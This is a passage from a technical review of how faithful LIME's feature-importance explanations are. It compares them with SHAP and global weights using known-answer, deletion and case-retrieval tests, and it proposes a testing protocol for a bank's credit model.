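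Rahnama and colleagues give an example with two yes-or-no features that both have a coefficient of 0.422. For a query with the values 1 and 0, the true scores are 0.422 and 0. Yet switching the second feature on would raise the log odds by 0.422, and switching the first off would lower them by the same amount. LIME would give both features weights of the same size, which is reasonable if the weights are meant to measure the effect of changing a feature rather than its contribution to this prediction.

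The same problem affects numerical features, because the true score depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the bank rescales income so that the average is zero, income contributes nothing for an applicant with an average income, but if the lowest income is zero instead, it contributes substantially for the same applicant under the same model. In the 2021 study, rescaling the features to run from 0 to 1, instead of to average zero, lowered LIME's score on logistic regression from 0.50 to 0.15, although the classifiers' accuracy hardly changed.

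The choice of similarity measure could also change which method came first. In the same study, local permutation importance came first by rank correlation, but LIME came first by both cosine and Euclidean similarity.

Local permutation importance provides a check on the benchmark itself. For a linear model whose features average zero, it gives each feature a weight of −w·x, which is exactly equal in magnitude to the feature's true importance. It should therefore match the true ranking almost perfectly. It scored above 0.99 on four of the regression datasets but −0.105 on one about earthquakes. Data preparation, and not only the quality of the explanations, probably affects many of these scores.

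The coefficients themselves can also be used as the true weights. Rahnama and colleagues object that this gives every query the same true weights. By that standard, one global set of weights would be perfect for a logistic regression, and any difference between local explanations would count as an error. The choice between coefficients and w·x can therefore determine in advance whether global or local weights score better.

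### Testing exact sizes

Carmichael and Scheirer tested the sizes of contributions as well as their order, and included interactions. They used models that add up several functions of one or more features each, so the contribution of each function is known exactly. For a joint function of debt and income, for example, they would compare its contribution with the sum of the explanation's contributions for debt and income. They also generated 2,000 artificial models and found that every method they tested became less accurate as the number of features and interactions grew.

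On models trained on real data, LIME's average cosine distance from the true contributions ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. It did reasonably well on neural networks trained on tabular data, at 0.06 to 0.19, and badly on models made of one smooth curve per feature, at 0.71 to 0.95. SHAP's distance never exceeded 0.05.

These results overstate the gap between LIME and SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer convert LIME's coefficient to a contribution by multiplying it by the feature's value, which only works if the contribution is a straight line through zero. If a feature contributes x², its contribution at x = 3 is 9 and its slope is 6, so a perfect local slope would give a contribution of 18. SHAP measures contributions relative to their average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the true average back before comparing. For a model without interactions, this almost guarantees that SHAP is correct. The test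 is a fair measure of LIME's coefficients as contributions, but a poor one of their accuracy as slopes.

### Models built to have known answers

Some benchmarks generate data from a formula, train a model on the data and treat the formula as the true explanation of the model. But the model may have learned something else. If the formula uses debt and the data also contain a feature nearly identical to debt, the model may rely on that feature instead, and the benchmark would then mark a faithful explanation wrong.

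Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid this by setting the weights of small neural networks by hand, so that each network does exactly what its designer intended. Each network tests a single kind of behaviour. In one, the effect of a numerical feature depends on a yes-or-no feature, as the effect of salary on a credit score might depend on whether the client is old or young. This is the same structure as f = x1·x2. In another, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, which doesn't change the final probabilities, so an explanation should give those features zero weight.

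A third network tests features for which a value of zero matters. In the researchers' example, a heart rate of zero affects a patient's predicted risk, so an explanation should give it a weight, but the w·x standard would give it none.

Hand-built networks show which behaviour a method can't handle, but they are much simpler than the models that people need explained. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues used a model of intermediate complexity, which they trained to rank search results by adding up the outputs of 100 small neural networks, one per feature. They treated each small network's output as the true importance of its feature. They then scored each explanation by how much its top features overlapped with the truly most important ones, combining the overlap over lists of every length.

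Standard LIME scored between 1.92 and 1.98 on this measure, hardly better than random weights, which scored between 1.85 and 1.95. Versions that sampled with random noise around the document scored between 2.21 and 2.44, but they also labelled the samples differently, so the improvement may not come from the sampling alone. The true importances are also less certain than they look, because adding 1 to one small network's output and subtracting 1 from another's changes both features' supposed importance while leaving every ranking unchanged.

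Known-answer tests are most useful for ruling out methods. A method that can't explain a model that is a simple sum is unlikely to explain a deep network, provided the test and the method use the same definition of importance. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a deep network may contain interactions and nonlinear effects that the simple model lacks.

### Deletion tests

Deletion tests work on any black-box model. The tester ranks the features by absolute weight, replaces each of the top few with a neutral value, such as its average, and records how much the output changes. If the weights are faithful, the output should change a lot. In a companion test, the tester replaces the lowest-ranked features instead, which should change the output little.

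*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), an audit of LIME and SHAP, applied a deletion test to models that predict the level of malnutrition in regions of Madagascar. The data had 253 records with 83 features, and the audit examined 30 test records. Its score after removing the top k features is

Fₖ = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

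The table gives average scores for the models before the researchers simplified them to reduce overfitting:

| Model and method | 3 removed | 10 removed | 41 removed | 82 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |

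By the formula, a score of 1 means that removing the features did not change the prediction at all, but *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* interprets a score near 1 as a sign of a noticeable change. For the neural network, removing LIME's top three features moved the output by only 1.6% on average, yet the paper treats the resulting score of 0.984 as evidence that those features are important. Removing SHAP's top three moved the output by 16%, so SHAP's choice was much better on this test.

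The flat line for XGBoost is harder to interpret. A score of 0.62 means the output moved by an average of 38%, whether the test removed three features or 82. The audit attributes the flat line to an overconfident model and concludes that the score can no longer distinguish good explanations from bad ones. But an output that didn't respond to deletions would score near 1, as the audit notes elsewhere, so at least one of the first three features must matter for some records.

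The XGBoost model may rely on very few features that both methods rank in the top three. Removing the other 79 would then make no difference, and the flat line would be an excellent result for LIME and SHAP. Or almost any three features might have had the same effect. The average also doesn't show how the change is spread across the records. If 11 of the 30 records lost nearly all of their original output and the other 19 kept theirs, the score would be about 0.63.

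A control with randomly chosen features would help separate these explanations, but the audit doesn't report one. If the model used a single feature, three random picks out of 83 would include it only 3.6% of the time, and the score for random picks would be about 0.99. LIME's score of 0.62 would then be strong evidence that LIME had found the feature. If random picks also scored 0.62, LIME's ranking would have done no better than chance on this test.

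The scores at 82 features are almost useless for judging either method. By that point, the test has replaced nearly the whole record with averages, so the model gets practically the same input however the features are ranked. LIME and SHAP therefore score within 0.001 of each other on both models.

### Random baselines and replacement values

The score that random weights get depends on the faithfulness measure. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) reports scores of 0.56 to 0.65 for random weights and 0.66 to 0.79 for LIME on a ranking-based measure. On the rank score in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), random weights scored about 0, while LIME scored 0.71 on California house prices and 0.31 on wine quality. A score of 0.6, which would be a good result on the second measure, would therefore be no better than chance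 on the first.

The test's result also depends on the replacement value. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six explanation methods changed with the value used to replace an image's deleted pixels. As with sensitivity, replacing a feature has no effect if its value already equals the replacement, even if the model relies on that feature.

Like shuffling, replacement can create implausible inputs, and the output may change a lot because the input is implausible rather than because the feature is important. Some researchers retrain the model without the deleted features to avoid this. But the retrained model can learn to use other features instead, so the test no longer measures what the original model relied on.

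Rahnama and colleagues ran deletion tests on the same models for which they had true scores, and the results often disagreed. For the logistic regression on breast cancer data, LIME had the highest rank correlation with the true scores and local permutation importance the lowest, but the deletion test put them in a different order:

| Method | Rank correlation with true scores | Deletion score (higher is better) |
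|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.88 | 23.8 |
| SHAP | 0.87 | 13.7 |
| Local permutation importance | 0.80 | 73.3 |

Because the two tests disagree, a deletion score can't replace a known-answer test. The disagreement doesn't show which test is right, since the true scores depend on a debatable definition.

A deletion test based on absolute weights also can't detect a wrong sign. In "not good", LIME ranks "not" first, and deleting it moves the output from 0.2 to 0.9, so the explanation passes. A stricter test would use the weights to predict the direction of each change. LIME's weight of +0.07 for "good" implies that deleting the word will lower the output, but a single call to the model shows that the output rises.

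Ribeiro and colleagues used the signs and sizes of LIME's weights in an experiment. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy, and called a classifier's prediction untrustworthy if it changed when they removed those features from the review. A simulated user then tried to identify these predictions from the explanation alone, by removing the marked features from LIME's linear formula and checking whether the formula's prediction changed. LIME outperformed the other procedures on both collections of reviews and all four types of classifier.

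However, only the Parzen method was judged by the same rule as LIME. For random and greedy explanations, the user rejected a prediction if its explanation contained any marked word. A random list of ten words contains at least one marked word about 94% of the time, so the user would have rejected nearly every prediction with a random explanation.

The bank could run a useful deletion test by removing one to three features at a time, trying more than one replacement value, and comparing LIME's ranking with both a random order and the global weights. It should also check whether each change goes in the predicted direction. Testing every combination of the four features for one applicant takes only 15 extra calls to the network per set of replacement values.

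### What each test can establish

| Test | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate fit | The linear formula reproduces the model's outputs on the samples tested | Whether the weights have the right features, sizes and signs | The surrogate's error at the query itself |
| Recall on a known model | The explanation includes the features the model uses | Their order, size and sign, and whether the explanation also lists unused features | Random selection and global weights |
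| Rank correlation with known weights | The features are in the right order, by one definition of importance | Signs (if the test uses absolute values), sizes, and more complex models | Global weights, and other definitions of importance |
| Distance from known contributions | The sizes and signs are right, by one definition of a contribution | Whether the weights are right as slopes, and more complex models | Weights converted to the same definition |
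| Deletion | Removing the top-ranked features moves this model's output more than removing others | The size and sign of each weight, and behaviour on realistic inputs | Random order, with several replacement values |

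## Tests of LIME against global feature weights

In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane compared LIME's weights with global ones by using each in the same nearest-neighbour retriever. On average, LIME's weights did slightly worse than those of two global methods and slightly better than no weights at all. Most of the shortfall comes from two of the seven datasets. The experiment measures how well the weights find similar cases, which is related to faithfulness but not the same.

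### How the twin-system experiment worked

Kenny and Keane trained a neural network with one hidden layer on each of seven public datasets. Four of the datasets have two classes, such as whether a credit-card customer defaults, and the other three have more. A retriever then answered the same queries by finding the k most similar training cases and taking its prediction from them. Such retrievers usually measure the distance between a training case x and the query q as

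d(x, q) = √( Σ |w_f| · (x_f − q_f)² )

where w_f is the weight of feature f. A feature with a weight of zero has no effect on the distance.

Kenny and Keane computed the agreement score, the share of test cases with matching predictions, for eight versions of the retriever:

- One used no weights, so every feature counted equally.
- Three used global weights, from perturbation, sensitivity and connection weights.
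- One used LIME. For each query, it ran LIME's code and used the absolute coefficients as weights for that search. The paper's table labels this LIME-based method "LLM", for "local linear model".
- Three used contributions, which divide the network's output for a case among its input features (in a linear model, coefficient times value). These retrievers replaced every training and test case with its list of contributions and searched among the lists.

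Before the comparison, Kenny and Keane removed every training case that the network misclassified. This left only cases whose labels matched the network's predictions, so the retriever's prediction could not differ from the network's merely because it had retrieved a misclassified case.

### The scores

| Dataset | Features | No weights | Perturbation | Sensitivity | Connection weights | LIME-based | Contributions (DeepLIFT) |
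|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect-4 | 126 | 0.812 | 0.861 | 0.849 | – | 0.834 | 1.000 |
| Thyroid disease | 21 | 0.988 | 0.974 | 0.985 | – | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Nursery | 27 | 0.790 | 0.943 | 0.966 | – | 0.878 | 1.000 |
| Adult census | 16 | 0.987 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Credit-card default | 24 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Bank marketing | 127 | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.964 | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0.967 |
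| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.895 | 0.947 | 0.877 | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.983 |
| Mean | | 0.911 | 0.949 | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.933 | 0.990 |

The unweighted retriever already agrees with the network 91% of the time, so the scores can't differ much. LIME's weights remove about 25% of the remaining disagreements, compared with 37% for sensitivity, 42% for perturbation and 89% for the best contribution-based method, which uses DeepLIFT.

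Perturbation beat the LIME-based method on six of the seven datasets, but on three of those six the margin was 0.005 or less. Connect-4 and Nursery account for 85% of the difference between the two methods' averages. On the other five datasets, perturbation averaged 0.968 and the LIME-based method 0.964. Sensitivity did better than the LIME-based method on four of the seven datasets, worse on two and the same on one, but without Connect-4 and Nursery its average was lower, at 0.959.

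Among the global methods, connection weights had the highest average, 0.954, but this figure is misleading because it covers only the four two-class datasets. On the same four, the LIME-based method averaged 0.960, doing better than connection weights on three and tying on the fourth.

Keane and Kenny conclude in their survey that LIME was "not appreciably better" than popular global methods. This is fair, if slightly favorable to LIME, because LIME's average was lower.

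Yet *Twin-Systems* also states that local methods do better on average than global ones. That statement depends on the contribution-based methods, which Kenny and Keane class as local and which average 0.979 to 0.990. The only other local method in the experiment, the LIME-based one, averages 0.933, which is below all three global averages. The paper's evidence for local over global weights therefore comes from contributions and does not extend to LIME.

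### Why LIME fell behind on two datasets

Connect-4 and Nursery contain only categorical features, which are turned into yes-or-no columns. Connect-4 records positions in the board game, with three columns for each of the 42 squares (empty, first player's piece and second player's piece). Nursery describes applications to nursery schools with eight features, which become 27 columns.

This kind of data is awkward for LIME, which switches each column independently unless the user groups them. Most samples would then contain squares that are both empty and occupied, or occupied by both players. The network's output for such boards may have little to do with its behaviour on real ones. Perturbation and sensitivity also create impossible boards, but they alter only one column of a real position.

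The number of features in each explanation could also matter. If Kenny and Keane kept LIME's default of ten, 116 of the 126 Connect-4 columns had no influence on the search. But Bank Marketing also has 126 columns, and LIME trailed perturbation there by only 0.005.

A third possibility is noise in LIME's estimates. At the default kernel width, LIME's weights for a table this wide are close to a global average, but LIME estimates them separately for each query from 5,000 samples. Perturbation averages over the whole training set, and Connect-4 has 67,557 records in all. If both methods estimate nearly the same quantity, the one that uses more data should be more accurate.

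The paper gives no kernel width, sample size or explanation length for LIME, so its results can't separate these causes. The causes matter to readers of the table because users can address them by grouping columns, lengthening explanations or drawing more samples. The two large gaps may reflect LIME's settings more than any weakness of local weights.

### How much chance could explain

Kenny and Keane split each dataset into training and test data only once and reported no error bars. They say they did not use cross-validation, which repeats a test on several splits, because they wanted to map one system onto the other whatever the split. The test data made up 10% to 33% of each dataset, and they chose the splits to be hard for the unweighted retriever. They also chose k, which ranges from 1 to 10, to suit the weighting methods in general, and they mention no separate data for choosing it.

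Some of the differences are tiny in absolute terms. The breast cancer scores are consistent with a test set of 57 cases, a tenth of the dataset's 569. Perturbation's 0.947 would then be 54 agreements and LIME's 0.930 would be 53, putting perturbation ahead by one case.

Random selection of test cases can't explain the two big gaps. Connect-4 must have had at least 6,700 test positions, so its gap of 0.027 has a standard error of about 0.006. Even with only 1,000 test cases, the gap of 0.065 on Nursery would have a standard error of 0.013. However, these standard errors don't include variation from retraining the network or rerunning LIME.

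The ranking is less certain to hold on other datasets. Perturbation's average lead across the seven is 0.015, with a standard error of 0.009. If the two methods were equally good and each dataset were a coin toss, there would still be a 12.5% chance that one of them won on at least six of the seven. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect LIME to beat perturbation, but it is only weak evidence that perturbation is better in general.

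Kenny and Keane ran the experiment with and without the misclassified training cases. Leaving them in lowered the agreement scores but hardly changed the order of the methods, so removing them is less of a concern than it may seem. Kenny and Keane also mention comparable results on five regression datasets, but don't give the numbers.

### Agreement is a score for retrieval

The agreement score is higher when the weights retrieve cases with the right class. Kenny and Keane treat a high score as a sign that the weights have high fidelity, but note that it does not show whether the retrieved cases make good explanations. However, correct local weights can lower the score, so it is an imperfect measure of fidelity.

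Suppose the bank's network ignores the first two missed payments but refuses anyone with five. For an accepted applicant with none, a local weight of zero is correct, since one missed payment would change nothing. But the retriever applies that weight to the entire dataset, not just near the query. It therefore treats a past applicant with five missed payments as no less similar than one with none, and may return a refusal. A positive global weight would have made the applicant with five missed payments less similar.

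The score also doesn't measure whether weights show the direction of a feature's effect, which was the main advantage of local weights in the model f = x1·x2. The retriever uses absolute values, so local slopes of +1 and −1 both become 1, the same as the global absolute weight.

Global weights have a further advantage in a twin-system because the retriever is local. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) argue in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* that a single retriever can imitate a whole neural network better than LIME's linear models can, because nearest-neighbour prediction is non-linear. For f = x1·x2, a retriever that weights both features equally will find past cases with the same x2 and a similar x1, and so predict the output well, whereas the best linear formula over all the data has an R² of zero. Global weights that work well for finding neighbours may therefore still describe poorly how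 the model treats one query.

If the bank's staff want to show a refused applicant a similar past case, the experiment's scores are directly relevant, and they favour global weights over LIME. Global weights also take little computation. The scores are much less useful if staff need to give the principal reasons for a refusal, because they then need to know whether the weights themselves are correct. Known-answer and deletion tests address that more directly.

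Evidence on whether retrieved cases help people is also scarce. In their survey, Keane and Kenny found fewer than five papers with adequate user tests.

### Do contributions agree by construction?

The contribution-based methods score almost perfectly, which seems to show that good local weights can far outperform global ones. These methods succeed partly because of how they use the network's predictions.

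For a network with several classes, the algorithm in *Twin-Systems* finds the class the network predicts for a case and computes the contributions to that class's output. It does this for the query and every training case, so two cases with different predicted classes get lists of contributions to different outputs.

Take a network with two class scores, 2·x1 for class A and 2·x2 for class B:

| Case | Features | Predicted class | Contributions to the predicted class | Distance from query, by features | Distance from query, by contributions |
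|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (3.0, 2.9) | A | (6.0, 0) | – | – |
| R | (2.9, 3.0) | B | (0, 6.0) | 0.14 | 8.5 |
| S | (5.0, 1.0) | A | (10.0, 0) | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Case R is almost identical to the query, but the retriever picks S because the network puts R in the other class. The two systems then agree. If the algorithm had computed contributions to class A for all three cases, R's list would have been (5.8, 0), at a distance of 0.2 from the query's. The retriever would have picked R, and the systems would have disagreed.

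Keane and colleagues describe this effect as intended. Contributions lead to neighbours that are "predicted to be in the same class as the test case" and whose important features are similar. This makes sense for justifying a prediction with an example. But they also treat the closer match between retriever and network as evidence that the retriever reflects how the network classifies cases. A retriever that used only the predicted class of each case, and none of its features, would score a perfect 1.000 once the misclassified training cases were removed.

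The scores fit this account. Perfect agreement occurs only on the three datasets with more than two classes, where DeepLIFT contributions lead perturbation by an average of 0.074. Networks for the two-class datasets have a single output, so the algorithm has no class to select, and the lead shrinks to 0.017. Kenny and Keane noticed the difference but suggested that it arises because the final layer of a multi-class network has more internal weights for the contribution methods to use.

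However, selecting the predicted class doesn't guarantee agreement. One of the three contribution methods scored 0.983 on the thyroid data, slightly below the unweighted retriever. DeepLIFT also leads on the two-class datasets, by a smaller margin, although contributions have some advantage there too. They add up to the network's output, apart from a constant, so cases with nearly the same contributions must have nearly the same prediction.

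The LIME-based method had neither advantage, because it weighted only the query and compared the original features. A like-for-like test would multiply LIME's weights by the feature values for every training case and search among the resulting lists, or give the contribution methods the same task as LIME. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.933 and 0.990 comes from the quality of the weights and how much from the way the retriever uses them.

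Kenny and Keane's second experiment used networks that classify images of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. DeepLIFT contributions raised the average agreement from 0.849 to 0.996. The experiment did not include LIME or global weights, and all the networks had multi-class outputs.

### Other twin-system tests

Keane and Kenny report that a 2004 Korean study of neural networks and case retrieval, by Park, Im and colleagues, found that local weights performed markedly better than global ones. Retrieval tests therefore don't always favour global weights. But as in the group's 2001 paper, the local weights came from a network trained to produce them, so the result doesn't carry over to LIME, which has to infer weights from a model trained to make predictions.

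Keane and colleagues cite Kenny and Keane's 2019 work and 2021 follow-up as evidence that contribution-based weighting gives good example cases for many networks, in both classification and regression. They rely on the 2019 experiment for the comparison with global methods.

With deep networks, the retriever often compares features the network constructs internally, as in the image experiment. Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, object that this sacrifices some transparency, because the weights no longer belong to individual input features. Weights on internal features would not help the bank write a notice.

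### Predicting flight delays

In *When a CBR in Hand is Better than Twins in the Bush*, Ahmed, Barua and colleagues (2022) set out to build a twin-system but came to prefer the retriever to the model it was meant to explain. They trained XGBoost on 5.9 million European flight records from May to August 2019 to predict how many minutes late a flight would take off. Each record had 42 features covering the flight plan, the weather and the aircraft's previous flight. They used XGBoost's importance scores as global weights for a retriever, which averaged the delays of the three most similar flights.

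The retriever's average error was 5.88 minutes on 158,147 records, against 9.22 minutes for XGBoost. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the retriever is more accurate and easier to interpret, but the two models were tested differently. XGBoost was trained on earlier months and tested on flights from September and October. The retriever was scored by leave-one-out testing, in which each record is predicted using all the others. Its neighbours could therefore include flights from the same days, with the same storms and airport closures. The records come from messages sent during the six hours before departure, so some neighbours may even have been other messages about the same flight.

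A lower error against actual delays doesn't make the global weights faithful to XGBoost, because a retriever can improve on a model's predictions by disagreeing with it. The relevant measure of faithfulness would be the average difference between the retriever's predictions and XGBoost's, which the study doesn't give.

Ahmed and colleagues next explained XGBoost with LIME and SHAP. SHAP's contributions added up to XGBoost's predictions almost exactly, as its design ensures. LIME's surrogate, fitted to 1,000 samples, differed from those predictions by an average of 8.62 minutes, which is nearly as large as XGBoost's own error in predicting delays. The surrogate therefore often gives a substantially different delay from the one it is supposed to explain. LIME's average error fell to 3.13 minutes on the 67,495 records with the most accurate predictions.

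They also used nDCG to compare the order of the features with two rankings derived from the retriever. This score has a maximum of 1 and gives more weight to agreement near the top of a list.

| Ranking used as the standard | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Global weights | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Global weights times feature values, rescaled for each flight | 0.82 | 0.81 |

(Another table in the paper gives SHAP's score against the global weights as 0.806. This is the same as its score on the second standard, so it is probably a copying error.)

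LIME's rankings were closer to the global weights than SHAP's were. With 42 features, this would be expected if default LIME mostly averages over the whole dataset. It isn't evidence that LIME is more faithful, because the test treats the global weights as correct. A local explanation that correctly differs from them scores lower, so no method could outperform the global weights on this test.

The second standard varies between flights but has the same limitation. It multiplies each global weight by the flight's value for that feature, then scales the products to add up to the retriever's prediction. Suppose the previous flight's delay has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 10 minutes, and spare time on the ground has a weight of 0.4 and a value of 5. The products are 6 and 2. If the predicted delay is 16 minutes, the contributions become 12 and 4. Because importance scores don't record the direction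 of an effect, spare time appears to add four minutes to the delay when it should reduce it.

Ahmed and colleagues say that the results of their comparison cannot establish whether any of the feature attributions is valid, and they ask whether their second standard is a suitable benchmark.

### Later tests with weighted retrievers

In 2025, four of the five researchers tried to make that standard more reliable. Islam and colleagues made 100 altered copies of each of 1,800 real flight records, which gave them 180,000 artificial records. They trained XGBoost on 144,000 of these and again built a retriever from its importance scores. This time, they tested both on the same 36,000 records. XGBoost was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 0.152 against 0.167 for the retriever, so the retriever's large advantage from 2022 disappeared. The two systems' predictions never differed by more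 than 1.22 minutes.

This is good evidence that a retriever with global weights can closely imitate XGBoost, at least on easy data. Most test records probably had several near-copies in the training set, because both came from the same original flight, so almost any reasonable weights would find a suitable neighbour.

Islam and colleagues also tested whether the highest-ranked features affect XGBoost's predictions more than the lowest-ranked ones. They multiplied one feature at a time by two to six and measured the change in the prediction. Over all the data, the top five features in the retriever's ranking changed the prediction by an average of 27.0%, compared with 15.9% for the bottom five. They report that this difference held within each of the six groups of flights in their data, whereas XGBoost's own rankings for the groups failed the test.

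The group results need checking before anyone relies on them. The retriever's figures are 27.0% and 15.7% in all six groups, the same as XGBoost's figures for the full data. Six different sets of flights are unlikely to give the same averages to a tenth of a per cent. If the calculation accidentally used the full data each time, the results don't show that global weights are faithful within each group.

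In *AGREE*, Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023) used explanations of neural networks to weight a retriever on eight datasets. They combined explanations from LIME, SHAP and other methods into one set of weights, either local (computed for each query) or global (averaged over the dataset). For local weights, their more elaborate way of combining explanations matched or beat a simple average of the feature rankings on seven of the eight datasets, but it brought no significant improvement for global weights. They suggest that averaging over the dataset loses information.

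The combined weights mix several methods, so we can learn little about LIME alone from this result. Pirie and colleagues also scored the retriever on how well it predicted the true outcomes. This score can penalise faithfulness, because if a network wrongly relies on an irrelevant feature, a faithful explanation will give that feature a large weight and make the retriever less accurate.

### A protocol for comparing them on one model

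Results from seven small networks can't establish which weights suit the bank's own model. A fair comparison on that model should vary only whether the weights are local, but perturbation and LIME also differ in how they alter the data and how many records they use. The best control is therefore the mean of LIME's own absolute weights over many applicants. If LIME's local weights do no better than this mean, fitting them separately for each applicant has gained nothing.

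A second useful control is to give each applicant the LIME weights of another applicant, chosen at random. These weights have the same noise and typical sizes as the applicant's own, but they explain the model's prediction for the other applicant.

| Weights given to the retriever | What it means if the applicant's own LIME weights do better |
|---|---|
| None | LIME's weights carry some information about which features matter |
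| Another applicant's LIME weights | The differences between LIME's explanations are useful |
| Average of LIME's absolute weights | Local weights beat global ones from the same method |
| Perturbation or sensitivity | LIME beats global methods that cost far less |

The full test has seven steps:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test records. Replace the training labels with the network's own predictions. This achieves what Kenny and Keane wanted from removing misclassified cases, without discarding any records.
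2. Compute the global weights from the training records only, including LIME's average over a few hundred of them.
3. Run LIME on each test record with the ranges turned off and all features kept, treating the columns of a categorical feature as one. Use the default kernel width and at least one narrower width.
4. Give every set of weights to the same retriever, with the same scaling of features and the same k. Choose k and the narrower width on the validation records.
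5. Record the agreement scores. If the test includes contributions, compute them for the same class in every case, and include a retriever that knows only the predicted class.
6. Test the signed weights directly, by checking how well they predict what happens to the network's output when an applicant's features change.
7. Repeat everything with several data splits and retrained networks, and rerun LIME with different random samples.

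Step 6 is necessary because agreement scores ignore signs and depend on the retriever. For each test applicant, the bank can find similar real applicants, copy one or two of their feature values, and have the network score the result. The predicted change is the sum of each weight times the change in its feature. (With the ranges off, the LIME package gives slopes per standard deviation, so the changes must be in the same units.) A convenient score is

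1 − Σ(actual change − predicted change)² / Σ(actual change)²

This measure is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for weights that do no better than always predicting no change. Suppose the network's score falls by 0.10, while LIME's weights predict a fall of 0.08 and a global linear surrogate predicts 0.04. For this one change, the measure is 0.96 for LIME and 0.64 for the global surrogate. The comparison requires signed global weights, so it can't include perturbation or sensitivity.

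Comparing agreement scores takes more test records than one might think. When two retrievers are tested on the same applicants, the difference between their scores depends only on the applicants for whom exactly one of them agrees with the network. Suppose that among 1,000 applicants, only LIME agrees with the network on 30 and only the global weights agree with it on 45. The global weights lead by 0.015, the same margin as perturbation's over LIME in the 2019 experiment. The standard error is about √75 / 1,000 = 0.009, so the lead could easily be chance. With 4,000 applicants and the same proportions, the standard error would fall to 0.004 and the lead would be convincing.

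With LIME's default number of samples, explaining 1,000 test applicants and another 500 applicants to compute LIME's average takes 7.5 million calls to the network. Step 6 makes 20 changes per test applicant, which adds only 20,000 calls.

The bank should decide in advance which test result matters for which purpose. If LIME predicts changes better than a global surrogate but retrieves cases no better than perturbation, the bank should use LIME for the reasons in a notice and the global weights for finding similar past applicants. If the average of LIME's local weights does as well on both tests as the local weights themselves, the bank can compute the average once and stop running LIME for every applicant.

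## Why LIME's explanations change, and how to steady them

If the bank runs LIME twice on the same refused application, debt may top one list of reasons and missed payments the other. The applicant and the network are the same both times, so the difference comes from LIME's random samples. Explanations can also differ between two nearly identical applicants. LIME's ranges can cause this, but so can a real difference in how the network treats them, in which case faithful explanations must differ too.

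### Random samples and close contests

Each run of LIME draws new perturbed samples, so each coefficient is an estimate with a standard error, which is the typical distance between one run's value and the average over many runs. For a yes-or-no feature, when all samples have similar weights, it is roughly

SE = s / √(n·q·(1 − q))

Here n is the number of samples, q is the share of samples in which the feature is 1, and s is the standard deviation of the surrogate's errors. The network always returns the same score for the same input, so s measures only how far the network's scores are from the surrogate's linear formula. If the network followed the formula exactly, s would be zero and every run would give the same coefficients.

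With 1,000 samples, quartile ranges and s = 0.27, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.02. Suppose that over many runs the coefficients average −0.10 for debt and −0.08 for missed payments, a gap of 0.02. LIME samples the features independently, so the two errors are nearly independent and the gap has a standard error of √(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028. The average gap is then 0.71 standard errors above zero. Under a normal distribution, missed payments will outrank debt in about 24% of runs, and two runs will disagree about the order 36% of the time.

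Four times as many samples would halve both standard errors and cut the share of swapped runs to about 8%. The package's default of 5,000 samples would cut it to 6%. If the gap were 0.01, the bank would need four times as many samples for the same reliability.

Feature selection makes these small differences visible. If the explanation could include only one of the two features, 24% of runs would leave out debt, even though its coefficient had barely changed.

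Lasso, which the 2016 paper used to select features, adds them one at a time, and the order can change from sample to sample when features are nearly tied. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) tested it on the formula x1 + 0.75·x2 + 0.7·x3 with no noise in the output. With 1,000 random samples, x3 entered before x2 in about 20% of runs. The paper also ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast cancer dataset, with a random forest as the black-box model and up to five features per explanation. Only three features appeared consistently. Both tests used Lasso and 1,000 samples, so they may overstate the instability of the current package, which uses neither by default.

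### Range boundaries and real changes in the model

In tabular data, a tiny change in the query can move a value into another range. Suppose the network's average scores for the four debt ranges are 0.72, 0.66, 0.54 and 0.48. With a wide kernel, an applicant who owes $24,999 is in the third range and gets a debt weight of 0.54 − 0.62 = −0.08. An applicant who owes $25,001 is in the fourth and gets 0.48 − 0.64 = −0.16. The second weight is twice the first, even if the network gives both applicants almost the same score.

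More samples don't remove the jump, because the quantity LIME estimates itself jumps. The weights change gradually without ranges, but some users prefer ranges because they produce readable rules. *Beyond Feature Importance* (2026), for example, divides every continuous feature into ranges for this reason.

Other changes in LIME's explanations correctly reflect the model. In f = x1·x2, the slope of x1 reverses when x2 flips from −1 to +1, so two queries that differ only in x2 should get opposite weights for x1. A decision tree can likewise apply different rules to applicants on either side of a threshold. Explanations of similar queries should therefore be similar only where the model behaves similarly.

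### How to measure the changes

For reruns, the bank can keep the query fixed, change only the random samples and compare the results. Take three runs that give these weights:

| Run | Debt | Missed payments | Income | Years in job | Top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.12 | −0.07 | +0.05 | +0.01 | Debt, missed payments |
| B | −0.08 | −0.09 | +0.04 | +0.02 | Missed payments, debt |
| C | −0.10 | −0.08 | +0.09 | 0.00 | Debt, income |

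The spread of one feature's coefficient over R runs is its standard deviation:

SDⱼ = √( Σᵣ (wⱼᵣ − w̄ⱼ)² / (R − 1) )

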